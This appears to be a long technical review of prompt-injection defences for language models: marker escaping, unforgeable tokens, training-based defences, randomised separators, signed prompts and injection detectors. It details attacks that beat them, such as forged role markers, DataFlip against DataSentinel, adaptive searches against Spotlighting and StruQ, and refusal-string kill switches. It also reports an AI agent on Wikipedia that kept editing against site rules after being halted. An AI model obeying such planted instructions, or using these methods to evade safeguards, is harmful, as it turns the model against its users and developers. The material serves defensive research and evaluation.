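Handlebars is a popular program for filling in templates, and Microsoft's AI application toolkit, Semantic Kernel, uses it for prompts. By default, Handlebars escapes angle brackets and a few other characters by replacing them with HTML codes, but developers can choose to insert text unchanged. It never alters square brackets, colons or hash signs. Escaping therefore breaks all the markers in OpenAI's ChatML format, Llama-3's format and XML-style tags, all of which use angle brackets, and four of the six in Llama-2's format. It doesn't affect Markdown headings or speaker names followed by a colon.

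Rashidi wrote 16 scenarios in which the attacker controlled one document or message in a prompt and used it to tell the model to abandon its task and output a certain word. Each scenario ran three times. The table gives the attack success rate first with the text unchanged, then with it escaped.

| Markers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% / 94% | 88% / 90% | 100% / 100% |
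| Markdown headings | 100% / 100% | 88% / 88% | 88% / 88% |
| Names with a colon | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 96% / 98% |
| Llama-2 | 88% / 52% | 33% / 0% | 100% / 94% |
| ChatML | 96% / 94% | 15% / 10% | 88% / 90% |
| Llama-3 | 100% / 100% | 56% / 12% | 100% / 94% |
| XML-style tags | 100% / 100% | 94% / 75% | 100% / 94% |

Escaping the markers could substantially reduce attacks only on GPT-4o mini, because Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the planted instruction, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini nearly always obeyed it even without markers. On GPT-4o mini, escaping cut the success rate of Llama-3 markers from 56% to 12%, or from about nine scenarios to two, but had no effect on attacks that used Markdown headings.

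That drop may overstate the protection, because in every test the developer's prompt used the same kind of markers as the attack. A real attacker facing a prompt in Llama-3's format could use a Markdown heading instead, which would pass through unchanged. Rashidi didn't test such mixtures. In another test, the planted text asked for a secret from the developer's instructions, and escaping made no statistically significant difference on any model.

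Escaping could help more on servers that turn typed markers into genuine special tokens, because it would prevent that conversion. Rashidi sent each prompt as a single user message, so the markers probably reached the models as ordinary text.

The effect of escaping a marker also depends on the method. In Deng and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3-8B, escaping markers with HTML codes roughly halved the probability of a malicious tool call. Yang and colleagues swapped characters for full-width versions that look almost the same, but forged user turns still succeeded 94.7% of the time, so a model can evidently recognise a marker in unusual lettering.

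### Making genuine markers impossible to type

Splitting typed markers into ordinary tokens stops attackers from forging special tokens and leaves the text intact. But when Yang and colleagues examined the tokenisers of 256 popular chat models, all of them turned markers in a user's message into real special tokens by default.

The usual remedy is a setting that splits special tokens, but 56.6% of the tokenisers remained vulnerable with it switched on. It failed on 84.7% of those in the Qwen family and on none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The setting applies only to tokens that the developer has declared special, and many developers don't declare the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning. These markers are among the most useful to an attacker because an agent reads web pages and emails through its tools.

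It isn't obvious that the special token matters, since splitting markers into separate characters made almost no difference in the experiment by Deng and colleagues. Zhan and colleagues tested this more thoroughly. They planted forged markers in a tool's result and changed only how the tokeniser encoded them. Splitting a marker also makes the prompt longer, so they compared it with a prompt that kept the special tokens and had the same number of extra tokens elsewhere:

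Δ = success rate with special tokens − success rate with split markers

The difference was between 39 and 66 percentage points on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. On Qwen3-8B, the model Deng and colleagues had used, it was only 8 points but rose to 50 when the researchers stopped the model from reasoning before it acted. Apparently Qwen3-8B could identify a turn marker from its text by reasoning. Deng and colleagues had also selected attacks that already worked almost every time, which left little room to see a difference.

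Yang and colleagues propose a scheme that closes the gap in the usual setting. They give each control token a number but no text, and the template inserts the numbers directly. For any text t that an attacker might type,

E(t) ∩ C = ∅

where E(t) is the set of tokens that the text becomes and C is the set of control tokens. The two sets never overlap, so no spelling can produce a real marker. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, at 88.9%, and the models got 59.9% of the copying and counting tasks right.

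Preventing attackers from inserting real special tokens did little to stop forged user turns when the system prompt contained only a task, lowering their success rate from 99.9% to 92.8%. Misspelled markers already succeeded 93.0% of the time, so real special tokens could add little. The defence also raised the success rate of forged system turns from 46.9% to 68.0%. Exact system markers had been less effective than the instruction alone, and without the special tokens, the instruction stayed in the user's turn.

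The results were very different when the system prompt told the model to treat the user's message as data. This cut the success rate of plain instructions to 4.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and to zero on Ministral-3-8B, but forged user turns still worked 98.3% and 99.0% of the time, respectively. With unforgeable markers, those rates fell to 50.0% and 23.3%. On Qwen3.8-27B, the success rate of forged tool results fell from 53.4% to 0.7%. The special token matters most when a model already resists plain instructions, which may be why Zhan and colleagues found larger effects than Yang and colleagues did with the bare task.

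### Training a model to respect the boundary

Unforgeable markers show a model where untrusted text begins, but the model still has to ignore instructions in that text. *StruQ* (2024) describes a defence that trains the model to do so. A program puts reserved tokens around the trusted prompt and the untrusted data, and deletes any copies of them from the data. It repeats the deletion until none are left, because one pass can create a new copy. For example, deleting "cat" once from "cacatt" leaves "cat". The developer then trains the model on examples where both parts contain instructions and the correct answer follows only the trusted ones.

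SecAlign, a successor, trains the model on two answers to each example so that it learns to prefer the one that ignores the planted instruction. *SecPO* (2026), which describes a newer method of this kind, assumes that data can't escape its assigned role but notes that fake separators may still make the model respond as if it had.

Zhu and colleagues present their substitute tokens as a way around the kind of deletion that StruQ uses, but they tested them on ordinary chat models without StruQ's training. Their results show that deletion alone is weak, but not how a model trained to ignore instructions in data would respond.

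Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, looked for a defence that developers could switch on and off. They add five new tokens at the very start of the input and train only those tokens' embeddings, about 20,000 numbers in all, while the model itself stays the same. Training minimises

L = −log p(y | [t; x])

where t stands for the new tokens, x for the rest of the input and y for the right answer. Half of the training examples contain a planted instruction, and the right answer ignores it. StruQ's reserved tokens mark the border between prompt and data. DefensiveTokens mark nothing, and instead change how the model handles everything after them.

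The researchers compared the defences on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used each model's existing role markers, so the StruQ figures measure its training but not its reserved tokens or filter. The table gives averages calculated from their per-model results. Fixed attacks used ready-made wording. In the optimised attacks, an attacker with full access to the model and the defence used gradients to search for a string that would defeat them. The last column shows how often a judge model preferred the tested model's replies to GPT-4 Turbo's when there was no attack.

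| Defence | Fixed attacks | Optimised attacks | Agent tasks (InjecAgent) | Replies preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 95.2% | 26.6% | 29.8% |
| A sentence telling the model to ignore instructions in data | 58.5% | 97.9% | 33.3% | 27.4% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.7% | 48.8% | 5.2% | 29.7% |
| StruQ, whole model trained | 0.0% | 28.8% | 0.6% | 28.1% |
| SecAlign, small added part trained | 0.6% | 37.4% | 2.0% | 28.7% |

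All three trained defences nearly eliminated the fixed attacks, while the warning sentence did little and made some attacks more successful. DefensiveTokens reduced quality the least but gave weaker protection against optimised attacks and on agent tasks. On Qwen2.5, for example, 15.8% of the agent attacks succeeded against DefensiveTokens, compared with 0.5% after StruQ's training.

The effect on reply quality also varied between models. On a second set of tasks, full StruQ training cut the share of preferred replies from 50.5% to 31.3% on Falcon3, but raised it slightly on Llama-3. Putting the five DefensiveTokens at the end of the input instead of the start stopped every fixed attack on Llama-3.1, but the share of its replies that the judge preferred fell from 28.5% to 5.1%.

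DefensiveTokens don't need to be secret, since the optimised attacks used their embeddings. An ordinary token would also be a poor substitute for one, because the absolute values in a DefensiveToken's embedding added up to 4,332 on average in Llama-3.1, compared with 34 for ordinary tokens.

*LTBD* (2026) combines the two approaches by using learned tokens to show where each piece of text came from. It leaves the model unchanged and trains the embeddings of four tokens, which mark the beginning and end of the trusted instruction and of the outside data.

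These defences don't stop jailbreaks, in which the harmful request is in the part of the prompt that the model is trained to obey.

### Claude's refusal test string

Deletion worked better against Anthropic's refusal test string, which was fixed, public and meaningless. The string let developers test how their applications handled a refusal partway through an answer, which can leave an application with part of a reply and no explanation.

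In March 2026, Wikipedia editors used the string against an AI agent built on Claude. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent had been writing articles, which broke the site's rules. It fell silent after an editor posted the string. When someone tried again about a week later, the agent kept going and complained about the editors' conduct. An editor found evidence in public code that the operator had changed the software in between.

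*The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), the agent's own blog post, describes scheduled sessions that failed whenever they fetched the agent's Wikipedia talk page. The sessions left no error message, only records of policy violations, which suggested that the agent had done something wrong. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then changed the software to replace the string before the model read it, and cleared the saved history, which still contained copies.

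Some people used the string to keep Claude off their websites. Aphyr, a blogger tired of AI-written spam, added it to every page of his site. In his tests, it stopped Claude only when he formatted it as code, and Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of the latest version. The security researcher morattisec reported that Claude seemed to refuse even when given a link to the documentation page and asked what the string was.

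A planted copy could also hide wrongdoing. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* gives the example of an automated audit. If the document under review contains the string, the model may stop before it runs any checks, and carelessly written software could record the audit as finished. Olejnik advises developers to filter out the string before assembling the prompt, and to treat any such stop as an incomplete audit.

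Filtering suits this kind of keyword better than role markers. A model may obey a misspelled role marker because it resembles the real one, but an attacker can't paraphrase a meaningless test string. The filter still has to cover every route into the prompt. A coding session published on Traces describes a filter in Clawdbot, a personal AI assistant, that broke up the string with spaces. The filter checked the user's latest message but not the earlier conversation, so a copy already in the history could have remained.

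According to Frichette, Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026. It could have avoided the problem by letting developers request a test refusal through a setting outside the text that the model reads. A web page can add to that text, but it can't change an application's settings.

Attackers can still try to provoke refusals without a reserved string. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes malware that carries forbidden text near the start of its code, in the hope that an AI scanner will refuse to read further. This is less predictable than using a reserved string. It works only on scanners that pass the file to a model without clearly marking it as untrusted data, and it does not stop conventional malware detection.

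## Does randomising the markers help?

Besides deleting or escaping markers, an application can keep changing them so that an attacker doesn't know what to write. This is practical for separators, which get their meaning from the instructions in the prompt. It is much less practical for role markers, because the model learns those in training and a random replacement would mean little to it. Random separators have a milder form of the same weakness, because the model hasn't been trained to treat those particular strings as boundaries.

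### The odds of guessing a separator

Suppose an application picks one of N separators at random for each request. An attacker who knows all N and guesses once in each of k requests will be right at least once with probability

P = 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ

If the application picks one of 100 separators at random for each request, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of guessing correctly at least once in ten tries and a 63% chance in a hundred. If the application kept the same separator, the attacker could rule out each wrong guess and would be certain to find it within a hundred tries.

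These figures assume one guess per request, but an attacker could fit all 100 separators on a single web page, so one would always be right. The 99 wrong ones might make the text less convincing, but that isn't a reliable defence. A small pool protects mainly against attackers who don't know what is in it.

Long random strings, by contrast, are impractical to guess. Five tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form 32,000⁵ strings, or about 3 × 10²². Trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take about a million years. An attack that gets past such a string must therefore have obtained the string or worked without it.

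### A random string after the safety reminder

Zhao and colleagues used random tokens to defend against their own SQL Injection Jailbreak, which makes the real assistant marker look like part of an answer that has already begun. They started from an existing defence, Self-Reminder, which adds sentences about responsible behaviour to the system prompt and after the user's message. The second reminder comes between the attacker's text and the real assistant marker, so the attacker's imitation no longer matches what follows it.

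An attacker can ask the model to repeat the sentence that comes next, then copy the leaked reminder into the attack. To prevent this, the researchers designed Self-Reminder-Key, which puts five random tokens after the reminder and changes them in every round of the conversation. The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests that each model answered. A reply counted as an answer if it contained no stock refusal phrases.

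| Model | No attack | Attack, reminder secret | Attack, reminder leaked | Attack, random tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8% | 4% | 94% | 2% |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 10% | 92% | 92% |
| Vicuna | 2% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral | 88% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

On the two Llama models, the leak removed the reminder's protection, and the random tokens restored it. On DeepSeek, the reminder also worked while it was secret, but the random tokens did not restore its protection after the leak.

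Zhao and colleagues attribute the split to the stronger safety training of the Llama models. That fits Mistral, which answered 88% of the requests without any attack, but Vicuna and DeepSeek also refused most of the requests when there was no attack. A more specific explanation is that the attack had to fool only some models about the marker. Removing the passage that introduced the forged marker had weakened the attack much more on Llama-2 than on most of the other models, where it worked almost as well without the passage. The opening words of a willing answer were probably enough to make those models comply, and randomising the markers doesn't remove those words.

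The Llama results may also be too favourable, because the researchers built the attack for the leaked reminder and did not adapt it to the random tokens. An adaptive attacker could tell the model to expect an unknown string at the end. The sample is also small, and an attack with a true success rate of about 6% could still have no successes in 50 requests. All five models date from 2023 or 2024.

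### Drawing separators from a pool

Polymorphic Prompt Assembling applies the same idea to prompt injection. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) first describes an application that puts the user's text between curly brackets and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside them. An attacker who knows this can type a closing bracket, an instruction and a new opening bracket, so that the instruction seems to be outside the user's text. Polymorphic Prompt Assembling instead picks a random pair of separators for each request, puts the user's text between them and names the pair in the system prompt.

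They calculate the chance that an attacker who knows the whole pool will succeed as

P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × q

where n is the number of separators and q is the average chance that an attack works even though its guess is wrong. The first term is the chance of a correct guess, which the researchers assume always succeeds.

The pool had 84 separators, with q at or below about 5%. At q = 5%, the formula gives 6.1%, of which only 1.2 percentage points come from correct guesses. With 1,000 equally good separators the total would be 5.1%, and no larger pool could bring it below 5%. Randomisation reduces only the contribution from correct guesses, not how often the model obeys text that it should recognise as data.

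The researchers therefore focused mainly on lowering q. They wrote 100 separators, tested them against 20 strong attacks and kept the 20 that failed less than 20% of the time. They then had a language model produce variations on these and kept the best. Long separators made of repeated plain characters, with labels for the beginning and end, worked best. Emoji separators all failed at least 10% of the time. These results concern how clearly a separator marks a boundary, which would matter just as much if the separator never changed.

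The wording of the system prompt had a larger effect. With the same pool of separators, attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded 21% of the time when the prompt explained plainly where the user's text was and told the model to ignore instructions in it. The rate was 95% when the prompt instead declared a "valid input zone" and a "code red" for outside commands.

For the main test, the researchers combined their best separators and wording. They sent 1,200 attacks of 12 types to four models, five times each.

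| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 1.92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.28% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.17% |

These rates are low, but the researchers did not run the same attacks against a fixed separator, so the results don't show how much randomising the separator contributed. They also left adaptive attacks to future work. On Llama-3.3-70B, the most successful attacks were role-play (33.4%) and telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions (25.2%), neither of which depends on knowing the separator.

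### A new separator for every request

The 84 separators are public, because the researchers released their software. Even a secret pool would become less secure over time, because leaked separators would stay in use. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, replaced the pool with software that generates new separators for each request. The software combines the time, a session number and a random value, scrambles them with a hash function and puts 24 characters of the result into each separator. There are about 8 × 10²⁸ possible results, too many for an attacker to guess.

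They compared the two versions using fixed attack texts. The first three rows of the table come from 100 attempts per version and the last two from 30.

| Attack | Model | Pool of 84 | New separator each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters swapped for digits, with an urgent tone | Llama-3.3-70B | 88% | 38% |
| The same attack | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 38% |
| Misleading claims about the context | Llama-3.3-70B | 9% | 0% |
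| Instruction split into pieces | Llama-3.3-70B | 87% | 13% |
| Several tricks combined | Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 20% |

The drop from 88% to 38% is far too large to be chance. The seven-point drop on DeepSeek-V4-Flash could easily be chance, and so could the drop from 40% to 20%, a difference of six successes. Dorzhiev and Liu give a margin of error of 9 percentage points for 30 attempts at a rate of 50%, but that is the standard error, and the 95% margin is about 17 points.

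It is harder to say why the new version did better. It is meant to stop attackers from reusing leaked separators, but no separator leaked in any of the 100-attempt runs, and the attack texts were fixed in advance, so they could not have reused one. Something else must have lowered the success rate. One possible cause is the format of the new separators, which are long and plainly label the beginning and end. Those features had worked best in the original study. Dorzhiev and Liu could test this by giving every request the same separator in the new format. If the success rate stayed at about 38%, randomness would have contributed nothing to the improvement.

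The pool also did far worse in Dorzhiev and Liu's study than in the original, although both used Llama-3.3-70B. Splitting an instruction into pieces worked 87% of the time, compared with the 1.6% that Wang and colleagues reported. Wang and colleagues averaged over at least 100 attack texts of that type, whereas Dorzhiev and Liu repeated a single text, and the two studies judged success differently. A low average can include a few texts that nearly always work, and an attacker needs only one of them.

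The model still revealed the new separators. It repeated them in all 30 attempts when the attack text asked for the boundary strings, with either version. This agrees with the prompt extraction tests, in which most models revealed a random code they had been told to protect. The leak does less damage if a separator lasts for only one request, because it is useless in the next. Dorzhiev and Liu suggest that software should also check each reply for anything that looks like a separator before the user sees the reply.

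### Who checks the tag or the signature?

In both versions of Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, only the model distinguishes genuine separators from fake ones. *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives part of this job to ordinary software by putting random tags on the model's output as well as its input. For each request, the software generates five tags with an HMAC, which combines a message and a secret key into a string outsiders can't predict. One tag encloses the user's instruction and another the outside text. The other three are for the model's reasoning, its answer to the user and its response to anything else.

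The prompt tells the model to sort its output into these tags and shows it worked examples. The software then passes on only the text inside the tag for the user's answer. The model may respond to a planted instruction, but the user won't see that response if the model puts it in a different tag.

The researchers tested FATH on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, both now obsolete. The planted text contained an instruction to give the user a web address, answer an unrelated question or do a different classification task. For each defence, the researchers wrote an adaptive attack that took account of how that defence worked. The table gives the range of success rates across the three tasks, with 100 examples of each.

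| Defence against adaptive attacks | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61–84% | 60–98% |
| Boundary strings around the outside text | 69–100% | 64–93% |
| FATH | 0% | 26–34% |

In the attack on FATH, the attacker knew the method but not the tags, so they made up their own and told the model to put the planted answer in the section for authorised answers. On Llama 3 8B, this worked about 30% of the time. Because the software accepts only text inside the genuine tag, the model must have used that tag for the attacker's answer, so the attacker didn't need to forge it.

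On InjecAgent, a collection of agent tasks, FATH cut the attack success rate against Llama 3 8B from 99.3% to zero, even for the adaptive attack. It also cut the success rate of a gradient-based attack from 70% to zero, although that attack aimed only to make the model output one particular word.

The researchers also tested FATH on GPT-3.5 with individual parts removed. Without the random tags, the adaptive attack succeeded 6% to 18% of the time, depending on the task. Without the instructions for sorting the output, it succeeded 34% to 56% of the time. The tags evidently helped, but the instructions helped more. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring what the random strings add.

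The defence lowered the quality of replies to ordinary requests. A judge model's average rating, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 7.94 to 6.91 on GPT-3.5 and from 8.31 to 6.73 on Llama 3 8B. The researchers suggest this may be because the software removes the model's reasoning. They also had to write separate prompts for each kind of application.

*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) uses digital signatures instead of random tags. Software labels each piece of a prompt with its type, source and how far the model should trust it, then signs the text and label together with a private key. Before the prompt reaches the model, a gateway checks every signature and rejects the whole prompt if any is invalid. An attacker can type something that looks like a trusted label but can't produce a valid signature for it. The private key never enters the prompt, so the model can't leak it.

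Peh tested this with restaurant reviews that contained a planted instruction to give a top rating. Without the defence, the instruction worked in 141 of 150 attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 119 of 150 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the defence, it failed in all 300 attempts.

That drop must have come from the labels and rules in the protected prompts. The labels marked the reviews as untrusted, and the rules, which came at the start, told the model never to follow instructions in untrusted text. The signatures can't have caused the drop, because a language model has no reliable way to verify them, and in Peh's design the gateway may remove them before the model reads the prompt. Unsigned labels with the same rules might have worked just as well, but Peh didn't test that combination.

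The signatures protect against forgery, which Peh tested once. The attack text closed the untrusted section early and opened a false trusted one with an invalid signature, and the gateway rejected the prompt. Because this protection relies on mathematics and not on the model's behaviour, having only one trial matters less than it would in a test of the model.

An application that assembles its prompts in one place could get much of this protection with less effort by escaping imitation labels in untrusted text. Signatures are more useful when text passes through several systems before reaching the prompt, for example when one program labels a document and another retrieves it from storage weeks later.

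Rejecting the whole prompt also lets attackers stop the application from processing a document by planting a false label in it, much as people used Claude's refusal test string to halt agents. Peh leaves such denial-of-service attacks out of the analysis.

| Defence | What software checks | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Polymorphic Prompt Assembling | Nothing about the boundary | Where the untrusted text ends, and whether to obey it |
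| FATH | That the answer is inside the right tag | Which answer goes inside that tag |
| Prompt Fencing | That nobody has changed the text or its label | Whether to obey text labelled as untrusted |

Software can prove that a label is genuine, but all three still rely on the model to act on it.

### A secret that the attacker's text can use

Some defences use a random string to detect an injection rather than to mark a boundary. *DataSentinel* (2025) describes a detector that sends untrusted text to a separate language model before the main model reads it. The detector prompts this separate model to repeat a random seven-character key and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the reply, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text, so the detector flags the text. The developers trained the model to be unusually easy to distract, so that it would react to any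 planted instruction.

A key of seven random letters has about 8 billion possible values, but *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker doesn't need to guess it. The key and the attacker's text are in the same prompt, so the attacker can tell the model to repeat the key without knowing what it is. The paper's attack, DataFlip, instructs the model to repeat the key if the prompt contains a request to do so, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The detector therefore receives the right key and passes the text to the main model. The main model's prompt contains no such request, so the model carries out the attacker's task.

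The researchers give the probability that the detector misses the attack as

miss rate = ε₁ + ε₂

where ε₁ is the probability that the detector's model follows its own instruction and ε₂ is the probability that it follows the planted one. An ordinary injection escapes only in the first case. DataFlip escapes in both, because both instructions produce the key. Suppose the model follows its own instruction 2% of the time and the planted one 92% of the time. The detector would miss 2% of ordinary injections but 94% of DataFlip attacks. Training the model to be easier to distract lowers ε₁ but raises ε₂, so it makes the detector better against ordinary attacks and worse against this one.

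In a test with 500 random keys, DataFlip got the detector's model to return the key 94% of the time on average. Choudhary and colleagues also used the attack to plant seven kinds of task. For six of them, the detector caught between 1.3% and 12.7% of the attacks. For the seventh, summarising, it caught 53.5%, probably because it was trained on summarising tasks. In the most successful case, the attack passed the detector and got Claude Sonnet 4 to complete the planted task correctly 88.8% of the time.

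In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) beat the same detector another way, by training a language model to write attacks and rewarding it for those that came closer to success. One attack targeted an application that judged whether a text was positive or negative. It redefined the task as spotting spam and presented the text's sentiment as a clue. The application answered the attacker's question with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

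MELON is a defence that runs an agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the material. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the action probably came from the material and not from the user. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time against Llama-3.3-70B even without being told about the defence, because some of its attacks happened to work only in the first run. When given a full description of MELON, the search produced attacks that told the agent to behave normally when summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

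Unlike a weak password, these secrets can fail without being guessed. An attacker cannot guess DataSentinel's key and would gain little from knowing it in advance, because the attacker's text in effect runs inside the test and can adapt its behaviour to it. A random separator has the same weakness, since planted text can refer to the marker above it without containing a copy.

### Forging a marker or persuading the model to ignore it

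Randomising the markers makes it harder for an attacker to fake the end of the untrusted text, because doing so requires a convincing copy of the separator. The attacker can still try to persuade the model to act on text that is marked as untrusted, so the value of randomisation depends on how well that attack works.

Nasr and colleagues measured this for Spotlighting, a defence that marks trusted text with delimiters and tells the model to pay more attention to it. Their automated search used one language model to write attacks and another to score the results from 1 to 10. The search had access to the agent's response to each attempt and could make up to 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo tasks. The table compares its success rate with that of AgentDojo's standard attack, which uses fixed text. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3-70B with extra training against injections.

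| Model | Standard attack, no defence | Standard attack, Spotlighting | Search, no defence | Search, Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

On the first three models, the delimiters made practically no difference to the search. With or without Spotlighting, the median number of tries before the first success was 14 or fewer on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B, and 37 on Meta SecAlign.

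The exception is GPT-5 Mini, where spotlighting cut the search's success rate by 28 percentage points and raised the median number of tries from 58 to 73.5. The researchers expect that a larger budget, such as running several searches at once, would overcome the defence. They ran only one search per task, and results varied a good deal between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But making most attackers work harder still has some value, especially if the service can detect hundreds of failed attempts.

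Nasr and colleagues don't describe the delimiters as random, so their test doesn't measure what randomness would add, which is probably not much. Their published examples of successful attacks on Spotlighting contain no copy of a delimiter. In one, the attacker told the agent that it had to email a security coordinator before giving anyone a list of participants. In another, the attacker presented the email as a technical step needed to retrieve the full list. Both made the attacker's task look like part of the user's, and a model can accept that even if it correctly identifies the text's source. The researchers also found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without such defences. If forged delimiters had been important, the attacks on Spotlighting should have looked different.

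People also found successful attacks on Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues collected 265 of them in a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On one task, the share of submissions that succeeded was lower with the defence than without it on Grok 4 (2.7% versus 10.9%), but higher on Gemini 2.5 Flash (43.7% versus 28.8%). Participants chose which challenges to enter and how often to try, so neither difference is a reliable measure of the defence. The organisers didn't tell participants which defence they faced, so the contest does show that people can find successful attacks without that information.

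StruQ is a harder test of the same point, because its filter deletes any forged copies of its reserved tokens. Nasr and colleagues trained their attacking model against it, and the attack succeeded in every case they tried. Most of the successful texts imitated the style of a system prompt, for example by describing the format that an "output pipeline" supposedly required. The model followed these imitations even though the genuine markers were intact and in the right place.

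Yang and colleagues' tests of unforgeable role markers showed that preventing forgery helps most when a model already resists persuasion. However, models learn role markers in training, and nobody has shown an equally large benefit for an application's own separators. Random separators also don't stop an attacker from forging role markers inside the text they enclose.

Some defences avoid the problem by fixing the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. In a plan-then-execute system, the agent chooses its actions from the user's request alone, so a planted instruction can't add one, however persuasive it is. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail on most of the tasks. The restriction also limits what an agent can do. If a user asks it to read an email and do whatever the sender needs, it can't make the full plan until it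 has read the email.

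## Should a service hide why it refused, and can it detect probing?

The defences described so far change what reaches the model. A provider can also change the service's replies, because they are a black-box attacker's only source of information about control keywords. But honest users depend on the same replies when a service refuses them by mistake.

### What a reply gives away

| Feedback | What it tells a prober | How a provider could withhold it | Cost to honest users |
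|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | Which rule to word the request around | Use one standard refusal | They don't know what to change |
| Refusal category | Which filter reacted | Use one code for every refusal | Developers can't choose a suitable response |
| Token probabilities | Whether a change brought a refusal closer, even if the reply stayed the same | Don't return them | Developers lose a measure of the model's confidence |
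| Delay | Roughly when a filter acted | Hold every reply for a fixed time | Slower replies for everyone |
| The fact of a block | Whether this exact message got through | Send a false or weakened answer instead | They may rely on a bad answer without knowing it |

Delay matters less when a service openly states its reason, as two of the four chatbots in the MASTERKEY timing test did. The format of a refusal can also show a prober which part of the service refused, without any timing. In Claude's developer interface, a classifier's refusal arrives as a normal reply with a special stop code, a failed input check as an error, and the model's own refusal as ordinary text. Anthropic documents all three for developers.

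A provider can withhold the first four kinds of feedback and still admit that it refused. To hide the refusal, it has to send a response that looks like an answer.

In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, showed that block-or-allow replies can be enough to guide an automated attack past leading companies' filters. According to the paper, most earlier attack programs needed more feedback, such as confidence scores or written explanations. Withholding that extra feedback therefore still stops many attackers, but not the most capable ones.

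### Claude's refusal categories

According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for developers, when a safety classifier stops a request to a recent Claude model, the reply usually names one of five categories and gives a short explanation. The categories are cyber harm, biological harm, development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and other harms. Some refusals fit no category and come with neither a category name nor an explanation.

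The most that a reply can tell a prober depends on how many different replies are possible:

maximum information per reply = log₂(number of possible replies)

If a service shows only "blocked" or "allowed", each response gives an attacker at most one bit of information, enough to halve the number of possibilities. If it also labels refusals with one of five categories, there are seven possible outcomes, including an uncategorised refusal and an ordinary answer, and each response gives at most 2.8 bits. Categories could therefore cut the number of queries needed to a little over a third of the original number at best. The real saving is probably much smaller, because someone probing the biology filter will see the biology category almost every time a query is refused.

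Stated refusal categories help a tester more when a message contains two words that trigger different filters. Deleting words normally fails to identify the triggers in this case, but if the stated category changes when the tester deletes a word, that word is one of the two triggers.

An honest developer's next step depends on the refusal category. Anthropic recommends retrying many refused requests on another Claude model, and its service can do this automatically. It doesn't recommend another model for refusals in the reasoning category, because the usual cause is a prompt that asks the model to write out its thinking, for example in a scratchpad section. That wording may be in a tool description, where the developer might not think to look. If the refusal gave no category, the developer would have to find the wording by deleting pieces of the prompt, as an attacker would.

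Anthropic also makes probing more expensive by charging for refusals in the biology, competing-model and reasoning categories, even when the model has written nothing. It says this is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose these three categories because, as of September 2026, it measured few false positives in them. Early refusals in the other categories are free but count towards the customer's rate limit.

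### The dispute over Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its safety document described a filter, invisible to users, for requests about developing frontier language models. According to the passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic would make the answers to such requests less useful, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations. Fable 5 would not refuse the requests or pass them to another model. Fable 5's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology were visible.

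Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Together, these figures suggest a large effect on a few customers. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. The share would have been smaller if they sent more than average.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic backed down the day after the release. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the developer interface would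 return a reason. An earlier Anthropic guide listed only three refusal categories, none of them for AI development.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself, citing its ban on using Claude to build competing models and the risk that foreign adversaries would use Claude to improve their chips and software. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted the company to drop this kind of refusal.

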